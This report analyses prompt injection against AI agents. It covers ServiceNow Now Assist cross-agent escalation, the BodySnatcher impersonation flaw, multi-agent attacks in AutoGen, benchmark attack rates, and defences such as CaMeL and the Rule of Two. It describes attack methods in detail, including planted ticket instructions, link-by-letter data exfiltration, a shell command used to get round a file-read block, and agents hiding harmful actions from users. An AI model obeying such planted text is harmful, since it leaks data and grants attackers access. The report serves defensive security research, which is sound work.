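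*RFC 9449* (Fett, 2023) describes a way to tie a token to a private key that the application must prove it holds whenever it uses the token. Someone who copies only the token cannot use it. This protection fails if the agent can read both the token and the key, since an attacker could then ask the agent for both. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also issues short-lived tokens that work only for the agent that received them, but an attacker who has hijacked that agent can still use its permissions.

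## ServiceNow's assistant: one agent that calls on others

Giving an agent few tools limits what an attacker can gain by steering it. An agent that can only read and summarise support tickets should not be able to change anything, even when a ticket contains planted instructions. That protection weakens if the agent can call on another agent with more powerful tools. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of research into cloud software at the security company AppOmni, described an attack that exploits this in Now Assist, the AI part of ServiceNow's platform.

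Companies use ServiceNow to run IT support, HR requests and customer service. Employees file tickets, which the platform stores as records for staff to work through. About 8,400 organisations use ServiceNow, including 85% of the Fortune 500, according to AppOmni.

### How the agents find one another

Developers often connect agents in a fixed workflow that sets out which agent does what, but Now Assist agents can also work together without one. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent having trouble with a task can call the Orchestrator, a central program that coordinates the agents. The Orchestrator then looks for the agent best suited to the task.

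Costello identified three conditions for this, all of which ServiceNow's default settings met. The language model had to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically put agents on one team when a customer deployed them to the same chat assistant. Each agent also had to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marked agents as discoverable when customers published them. Costello writes that customers often did not realise their agents shared a team. A company that published two agents for unrelated jobs could therefore connect them unintentionally.

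Now Assist agents use delegated identity by default. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, the agent runs as a "dynamic user", taking its identity from whoever or whatever invokes it, including another agent. A customer can instead give an agent a service identity with fixed permissions.

### From one ticket to another

For his demonstration, Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One categorised IT incidents by reading tickets and summarising them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created an ordinary user account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's.

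As the ordinary user, Costello filed a ticket with hidden instructions in its description. He instructed any agent reading the ticket to copy in the description of a second, restricted ticket, and to find other agents if it could not do this alone. When the administrator had the first agent work on the ticket, Now Assist brought in the Record Management agent because the first had no tool for changing records. The restricted text then appeared in the ordinary user's ticket.

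| Step | Who or what acts | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Files the ticket with planted text | Ordinary user | Ordinary user's |
| Reads the planted ticket | Categorising agent | Administrator's |
| Takes over the part that requires changing a record | Record Management agent | Administrator's |
| Adds the restricted text to the planted ticket | Record Management agent | Administrator's |
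| Opens their own ticket and reads the result | Ordinary user | Ordinary user's |

Every permission check passed because, as in EchoLeak, the person using the agent had access to the data, even though the person who wrote the instructions did not. The attacker didn't need an image address or an outside server to get the text out, because he could already read the planted ticket.

The second agent contributed tools, not permissions, since the administrator's permissions applied throughout. Let P(u) be everything that user *u* may do, and T(a) everything that agent *a* can do with its own tools. An agent working alone can do only what is in both:

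P(u) ∩ T(a)

If it can call on agents *b* and *c*, its reach becomes

P(u) ∩ ( T(a) ∪ T(b) ∪ T(c) )

Someone who reviewed the categorising agent alone would have seen only T(a) and might have considered it harmless, as with Cline's issue bot.

In other tests, Costello's planted text made agents assign the administrator role to the attacker's account. On a system set up to send email, it made them send the contents of records to an outside address. He does not report how many attempts he made or how many failed.

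Costello left ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on during the tests, but it may have detected the planted text without blocking the attack. According to the July 2025 edition of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, the protection detected and logged suspected attacks, and customers could also set it to block them. Costello does not say which setting he used. The March 2026 edition gives blocking and logging as the default, although ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* still describes only logging as automatic.

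No real attack of this kind on Now Assist is publicly known. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, classes Costello's work as risk research, not an incident. Its compilers also found no published safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's agents, so there is no independent estimate of how often the attack would succeed.

### A vulnerability or a setting

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello partly agrees. He told The Hacker News (2025) that his discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. He and ServiceNow agree on how the attack works, but not on whether customers should have to prevent it.

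ServiceNow has a reasonable case, because its agents stayed within the administrator's permissions and customers may well want a ticket-categorising agent to pass work to one that updates tickets. ServiceNow cannot know which combinations of agents each company needs. Its *Agentic AI security and governance* describes the company's agents as operating securely "within the boundaries you define".

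But ServiceNow's defaults had set these boundaries for many customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also considers agent security a shared responsibility, but says developers, companies and users must make "deliberate choices" about an agent's authority. An administrator who doesn't know that two agents share a team has not made such a choice. An ordinary user was also able to read a ticket that the access rules barred him from opening.

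AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding, and launched a product for monitoring ServiceNow agents on the day Costello published it. ServiceNow confirmed the mechanism, so this interest gives little reason to doubt it. It is less certain that the whole attack worked on default settings. Costello writes that such attacks succeed only when the agents' tools run autonomously, without asking the user to approve each action. He does not say whether the tools in his demonstration ran autonomously by default or whether he changed the setting. In his later research, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records did ask for approval.

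The defaults for discovery were still a poor choice, because customers could not easily correct a connection they did not know about. ServiceNow could have required customers to connect agents deliberately, which would have been less convenient but left the feature available.

ServiceNow has since tightened other defaults. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that in December 2025 the company began requiring role masking, which restricts an agent to an approved subset of the user's roles. On new installations, ServiceNow also blocks everyone from using an agent until an administrator specifies who may use it. Existing customers have to opt in to this rule.

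Role masking could have stopped the Record Management agent from making someone an administrator, if the customer had approved only the roles needed for ticket work. It probably would not have stopped the copying, because the agent's job was to read and edit tickets. The rule about who may use an agent would have made no difference, because the administrator was allowed to use both agents.

Costello's own recommendations fit the attack better. He advises companies to put agents on separate teams by task, and to require approval for tools that change records or send email. Approval has a good chance of stopping this attack, because an administrator who had only asked for a ticket to be categorised would see a request to paste in text from a different ticket. Separating the teams doesn't rely on an administrator noticing this, but it also prevents some of the useful handovers that customers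 bought the feature for.

### CVE-2025-12420: impersonating the administrator

In January 2026, ServiceNow and AppOmni published details of another flaw Costello had found, CVE-2025-12420, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher. The damage again came through the Record Management agent, but the attacker didn't need to plant any text because ServiceNow misidentified the attacker as someone else.

Companies can connect ServiceNow's chat assistant to outside services such as Slack. The outside service presents a secret to prove that it is allowed to connect, and ServiceNow then matches the sender of the message to an account. For a new set of connections for AI agents, ServiceNow had supplied the same secret to every customer and accepted an email address as proof of the sender's identity. Anyone with the secret and an employee's email address could send messages as that employee, without a password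 or a second factor.

Costello considered this a fairly minor risk on its own. The original chat assistant followed fixed scripts, and its replies went to an address the attacker did not control. The agents made the flaw much more serious. Costello found that a message could start any active agent the impersonated user had permission to run, even one the company had never made available in a chat. The Record Management agent came with every installation. Costello impersonated an administrator and had this agent create a new account and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary reset process and logged in.

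Costello's first report described this agent as limited to tickets and related records, but here it created a user account. He does not explain the difference. A company relying on that description would have underestimated what the agent could do.

The agent asked for approval before each change. Costello could not see these requests but could predict them, so he sent the approvals, and ServiceNow accepted them as the administrator's. Requiring approval would have helped against the planted ticket, because a real administrator would have been answering, but it did not stop an attacker who could answer in the administrator's name. Costello says a second authentication factor would have stopped the impersonation. It would not have stopped the planted ticket, because the ticket's author and reader were both using their own accounts.

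AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared secret and removing the Record Management agent. According to The Hacker News (2026), ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run their own. The agent was therefore probably gone from many systems before Costello published the ticket demonstration in November. Customers can still build an equally powerful agent, however. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and CISA's assessment in the vulnerability catalogue GCVE also lists no exploitation.

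Nobody argued that this behaviour was intended. ServiceNow had failed to verify who was sending a message, a check that ordinary software can do, as it could have at Meta. In the ticket attack, ServiceNow had identified both users correctly, but its agents could not identify whose instructions they were carrying out. Costello calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The fault was in conventional login code, but the agents determined how much an attacker could do with it. The catalogue entry lists the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's role better than the faulty login.

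### The same weakness in other multi-agent systems

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrate similar attacks on systems unrelated to ServiceNow. They define privilege escalation by what the user's request requires. If T_q is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil request *q*, an agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action τ for which

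τ ∉ T_q

Messages to other agents also count as actions. By this definition, the ticket attack was privilege escalation even though it passed all of ServiceNow's checks, because categorising one ticket does not require copying text from another. The definition is hard to enforce because Ji and colleagues assume an "oracle" that knows which actions are necessary. Companies let agents delegate partly because they cannot list those actions in advance.

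Their main example uses AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which an agent can message all the others at once. A user installs a web browser application from an outside developer. The application includes a search agent with hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before it searches. The search agent has no access to the lock, so it broadcasts a request for help, and the agent that controls the lock unlocks the door.

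Ji and colleagues also found that planted text could make a trustworthy search agent send the same request when the agent retrieved it. This version is closer to the Now Assist attack, in which both agents were ServiceNow's own. The permissions still differed, because both ServiceNow agents acted for an administrator who could read the restricted ticket, while in the smart home each agent had its own tools and only the lock agent could open the door.

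They report successful attacks on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other directly, so the weakness doesn't depend on ServiceNow's Orchestrator or on broadcasting. Passing a request along can also hide where it came from. The first agent reads a web page, but the second receives a message from another agent in its own system, and that message may not mention the page. A model trained to distrust instructions in web pages could still act on the message. The access-control system that Ji and colleagues propose is meant to address this by tracking the path that led to each tool call.

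The demonstrations show that the problem extends beyond one product, but not how common it is. Ji and colleagues call it "pervasive" across leading multi-agent systems, but their three closely related setups are limited evidence for that claim. Two use AutoGen and two use AIOS, and none is a commercial workplace product like Now Assist. They measured success rates for attacks on single agents, but relied on case studies for attacks that pass from one agent to another because they found no large benchmark for those.

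## How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

The researchers who attacked Copilot, Now Assist, OpenClaw and a copy of Cline's bot showed that their attacks could work, but not how reliably. Success rates come from controlled tests, in which researchers run many attacks under the same conditions and count how many succeed.

In a typical test, an agent gets a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, such as summarising the day's appointments. The researchers plant an instruction in something the agent will read. They decide in advance what counts as a successful attack, such as the agent sending a security code to an outside address. They score the user's task and the attacker's goal separately, because an agent can complete both, and because an agent that never finishes any work would otherwise look secure.

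### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a framework that several later tests use. It simulates an office with email, a calendar and cloud storage, as well as a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and paired every goal with every user task in the same setting:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases

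After each run, ordinary code checks what the agent changed in the simulated mailboxes, calendars and bank accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an instruction that manipulates the agent might also manipulate the judge.

These tests measure how many user tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, and how many it completes correctly and without harmful side effects when the planted text is present. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

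The main attack was a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the model and the user by the right name, 45.8% when it used no names, and 23.7% when it addressed GPT-4o as Claude. One attacker goal in the travel setting never succeeded because it required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, and GPT-4o often did only one. The test counted those runs as failed attacks, though a real user would have minded either action.

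The most effective defence tested had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, so that an agent asked to summarise emails would have no way to send one. This lowered the attacks' success rate to 7.5%. It cannot help when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases.

Those results are out of date because the models are old and the attacks were generic, but the framework is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes it as having more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to examine whether comparisons between 13 models still hold when the attack enters through a different part of the system. The most important change in later tests was to give the attacker more freedom.

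### Attacks written for one model

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of early controlled tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

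CAISI's staff then worked with red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute. They developed new attacks using some of the office tasks and tried them on others that they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Because the team had not tuned its attacks on the held-back tasks, this result suggests that it had found a general weakness in the model. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking settings, which the team had not designed them for.

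CAISI also added attacker goals closer to what a company would fear, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The average success rate across five goals was 57%, but the goals differed in both severity and success rate, so the average doesn't show which attacks a company should worry about. The goals included a harmless email and a ransom attack in which the agent had to send out the user's five largest files, delete them and demand money. The ransom attack rarely succeeded. Running a malicious program often succeeded, and could give the attacker control of the user's computer.

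When CAISI tried each attack 25 times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work the next time unchanged.

### Why fixed attacks give lower estimates

Companies and researchers often test a defence with a published set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

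One of their methods was an automated search in which a language model proposes variations of an attack, a program scores each one, and the search continues from the best. They tried it on a defence that marks the trusted text in the context and on another that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For a model that Meta had trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

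Tests with fixed attacks give low success rates partly because designers often build a defence using examples of known attacks. A test with similar examples then measures how well the defence handles the attacks it was built to stop. Published attacks may also have worked mainly against older models. A human attacker can also try something else when an attack fails, which a test with fixed attacks doesn't capture.

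Suppose a company trains its HR assistant to ignore any CV that gives orders to an AI system. A fixed set of such CVs would then almost never succeed, but a candidate whose first attempt failed could rewrite an order to look up salaries as a routine step in handling the application. In tests reported in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), the model Mistral Large attempted an unauthorised action in 2.7% of trials when planted text crudely demanded it, and in 45.9% when the text presented the same action as necessary for the user's task. But with Latam-GPT in Spanish, the same change reduced the rate from 24% to 4%.

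Programs that detect injections have the same weakness. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts resembled ordinary office instructions, as the EchoLeak email did.

The success rates for adapted attacks don't predict how often real attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, and they gave the search each detector's confidence score as feedback, which someone emailing a company's assistant usually doesn't get. Part of the increase from 1% to 95% also comes from letting the search try many times. Still, the results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence works.

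A defense that withstands an automated search can still fail against human attackers. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On the subset of cases where they compared the two methods, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case.

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger competition, run by the AI security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the US and UK institutes. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

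Each participant wrote text for a marked place in an email, file, web page or similar source. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and then reply to the user without revealing it. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

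In most scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary code to check the action and a language model to judge the reply, because code cannot easily recognise whether a reply conceals something. They therefore accepted some of the risk that AgentDojo's designers had avoided.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment rule lowered these figures. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply failed the judge's criteria in roughly half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that would be harmed whether or not the user noticed.

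Only one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, but participants still found at least one working attack against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one working attack in every scenario.

The success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report are averages over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average, so the rates are not an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Dziemian and colleagues describe them as one because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

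The comparison between models is more reliable. Participants saw randomised model names, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. Several developers of the tested models helped write the paper, but the hidden names made it hard for participants to favour any of them.

In AgentDojo, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task. The competition showed no such pattern. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, not statistically significant. Differences between developers' model families mattered more, which suggests that training models to resist attacks has an effect. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help companies understand the risks of models they might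 adopt.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will therefore make the strong model look safer than it is.

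### What repeated attempts do to a small success rate

Anthropic's browser agent had an attack success rate of 1% against an attacker who adapted and combined known techniques, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A rate that low can still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

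1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

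The formula overestimates because some cases are much harder than others. If attacks have a 1% chance of success in each of 100 test cases, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each case will succeed in about 63 of them. The average success rate is also 1% if attacks succeed half the time in two cases and never in the other 98. The attacker will then almost certainly succeed in those two and fail in the rest, however often they try. The single-attempt rate is the same in both situations, so a useful test has to repeat its attacks.

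An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect on the result, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. In the public competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants showed little sign of running out of ideas.

An attacker who talks to a support assistant sees every reply and can adjust the next request, while one who plants text in emails may never find out why an attempt failed. If the second attacker sends one email to each of 100 companies that use the same model, the results are still related, because text that works on one company's assistant will probably work on many of the others.

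### What developers report about their own models

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's cards separate results by the tools the agent uses, the number of attempts and whether the company's additional safeguards are on. VentureBeat took these figures from the cards for two models released in 2026:

| Model | Tools tested | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
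|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |

The same model resisted every attack in the coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface, attackers who could keep trying succeeded most of the time. The safeguards lowered that success rate, though it stayed above 50%. The table does not show whether Opus 4.8 was more resistant than Opus 4.6, because the tests used different tools and counted attempts differently.

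Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The size of the advance depends on the settings. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 across 129 environments either, with safeguards on and extended reasoning off.

Attacks may also sometimes succeed even when a test records no successes. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent might meet, and attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in 20. Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so they could succeed more often than a random sample would suggest.

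The Opus 5 card also compares several developers' models on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results. With 15 attempts allowed, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic had a reason to publish a comparison in which its own model did best, but an outside company built the benchmark, and Claude models had also done best in the competition.

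In Gray Swan's tests, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 0.5% for competition attempts, 2.5% for the rerun attacks and 4.7% for the "very strong" ones. Because the choice of attacks alone changed the rate about ninefold, comparing that 4.7% with the newer model's 0.2% doesn't show that the newer model is more than 20 times safer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. A model that resists planted text may therefore still comply when a user asks directly. These results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing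 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports only how well the model resisted known attacks on connectors, which link it to outside services. The result is a robustness score, where higher is better, so it cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's attack success rates. Testing only known attacks also has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues identified. The Gray Swan benchmark is a better basis for comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's.

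Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out too late for the competition, but Dziemian and colleagues included it when they reran the successful attacks. Of these attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that improvement is probably real, but the comparison favours the newer model because participants had written some of the attacks specifically to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to beat Gemini 3 Pro.

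### What the tests leave out

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. An agent with a 1% rate that reads 1,000 emails a day would be expected to fall for fewer than ten of them, because most emails contain no attack. To estimate how often an agent will cause harm, a company would also need to know how often people target it, which none of these tests measures.

The tests also use invented data and a standard set of tools, so their success rates do not measure what a particular company's agent could read or change.

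Most of these tests also stop when the agent finishes its turn, so they miss what happens afterward through connected systems. Cline's issue bot would have passed a test that checked only whether it could read the publishing tokens directly. Finding indirect routes like the one through Cline's cache requires testing the company's own deployment.

Test scores can also overstate the danger. Mellafe Zuvic counts an attack as successful when the model attempts an unauthorised action, even though his test software blocks the action. A company whose software also blocks it would not be harmed.

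In the tests Mellafe Zuvic cites, 12 cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A company's product may not use the model that scored well, and some models in each group were far from the average, so a company needs results for the exact model it uses.

These tests put the attacker's text in documents, web pages and tool results. The Instagram attackers typed their requests into the chat, so a model that resisted every planted instruction could still have passed those requests on.

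## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A model that ignores a planted instruction once may follow it another time, so its refusals make a harmful action less likely but can't rule it out. Ordinary software between the model and its tools can enforce a fixed rule instead. If the HR assistant is allowed to send email only to company addresses, the software rejects any other address, regardless of how an attacker got the model to write it.

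In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. An attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through, whereas a rule limiting which addresses the system can contact applies however the message is worded.

Fixed rules can also fail when they allow something their writers meant to prevent. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a rule that let Claude open a web page only if the user had typed its address or the address came from a search or a page Claude had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site on which Claude spelled out the user's name by following one link per letter. The rule allowed every link, and together the links revealed the name to his server. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links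 on pages it had opened. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused to open certain files through its file-reading tool, but the model could read them with a shell command.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta helps developers decide which permissions an agent should not have at the same time. It consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak relied on all three, and removing any one of them would have prevented the leak.

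Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available in June 2026, restricts it by limiting the network requests ChatGPT can make. Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk and reduced functionality. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker. His inference is reasonable, since few people would need the mode if they did.

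Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no way to send data out could still delete files or unlock a door. "Externally" also needs a broad reading. In the ServiceNow attack, the attacker could read the restricted text in his own ticket without it ever leaving the company's system.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to harmful changes. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, it advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

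- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from private data, or require a person to check each draft to an unfamiliar address. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

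The rule's diagram marks combining [A] and [C] as safe. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Cline's issue bot came close to this combination, since it had little sensitive access of its own but could write to a cache that a more powerful job used.

A company can also misjudge which properties its agent has. Copilot might have seemed to lack [C] because it could not send email, but displaying its answers could send data out.

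Meta's support assistant had all three properties. The email check would have been a reliable means of validation, but Meta's software failed to carry it out properly. The attacks began less than six months after Meta published the rule. Meta warns that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance if a user approves a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not replace least privilege.

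### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Many useful tasks need all three properties. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, permits the combination but controls how data moves between tools. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document.

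A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and sends it. Because this model never reads the notes, an instruction planted in them cannot add a step to the program.

CaMeL uses a second, quarantined model to read the notes. This model has no tools and returns the address and the document's name in a fixed format. Planted text can influence the model, but the model cannot send or delete anything itself.

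Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023, and the DeepMind researchers pointed out a flaw in it. A line in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then carry out the steps the user wanted but send the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL addresses this by running the program in its own interpreter, which records where every value came from. In simplified form, if the program computes *y* from the values *x₁* to *xₙ*, the sources of *y* are

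S(y) = S(x₁) ∪ S(x₂) ∪ … ∪ S(xₙ)

The extracted address therefore keeps the notes as a source, even though a model read them and wrote out the address separately. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their sources against a policy. A policy for sending email might allow addresses the user already trusts and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner matters a great deal. IsolateGPT, a related design, also has one model plan the work and restricts the models that carry it out. When Ji and colleagues planted text in documents that its planner read, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. When the text reached only the models below the planner, 3% to 6% succeeded.

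### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

The CaMeL paper, as Willison quotes it, claims "strong guarantees against unintended actions and data exfiltration". The design supports this claim by preventing untrusted text from adding steps to the plan, and the interpreter blocks any call that a policy forbids, whatever either model produces. The second protection depends on how well the policies are written. Neither protection ensures that the quarantined model's output is accurate, so a planted line could still falsify a summary that the user reads.

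The paper says that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

CaMeL also cannot complete some legitimate tasks. If an employee tells the HR assistant to follow the steps in the expenses policy, the privileged model would have to plan those steps without reading them. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes a similar case, in which a user wants an agent to do whatever a particular sender's emails request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (discussed in Willison, 2025) openly accepts this kind of loss. Its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks in return for better security.

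Isolation can make an agent much less useful. In tests by Ji and colleagues, an undefended agent made the correct tool calls 79% of the time on tasks that required two tools. With IsolateGPT, the rate fell to 37%, and IsolateGPT wrongly flagged 18% of the tasks as attacks. These figures don't apply to CaMeL, which plans and tracks data differently.

### Whether the reported attack breaks the guarantee

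Ji and colleagues also report an attack on CaMeL. In a simulated smart home, the owner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says her ID is in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added text to the message that gives the attacker's ID as the guest's. The quarantined model extracts that ID, and the agent lets the attacker in.

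The attack changed an argument, as the false address would have done in the request about Bob, but it left the plan unchanged, so CaMeL's guarantee about the plan held. CaMeL protects against changed arguments with a policy on the tool that grants access. Ji and colleagues describe the two models and the fixed plan, but they don't mention such a policy or discuss how CaMeL tracks sources. If no policy covered the tool, CaMeL had no rule to enforce and the attack fell outside its guarantee. The attack would have broken the guarantee only if a policy had forbidden the call and CaMeL had made it anyway, and nothing in their account suggests that.

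The attack shows that a fixed plan alone is not enough, and writing a good policy for this request is difficult. A rule that rejected every ID from a message would also reject the daughter's. The software could ask the owner to confirm, but he might not recognise his daughter's ID number. If the owner has made a list of family members that messages cannot change, a better rule would take the ID from that list.

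### Permitting a tool and authorising a call

Frameworks for building agents usually let developers choose which tools an agent can call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, and distinguishes it from authorising each call. A gate might give a support agent a refund tool, but it does not check whether this customer may have this amount refunded to this account. If nothing else checks those details, the model's output determines them.

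He examined the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments service. All three had capability gates, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were authorised before running it. LangChain does check in common cases that inputs have the right form, but an attacker's account number would pass because it has the same form as a legitimate one. The Stripe toolkit limits which actions an agent can take and can use a key with restricted permissions, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

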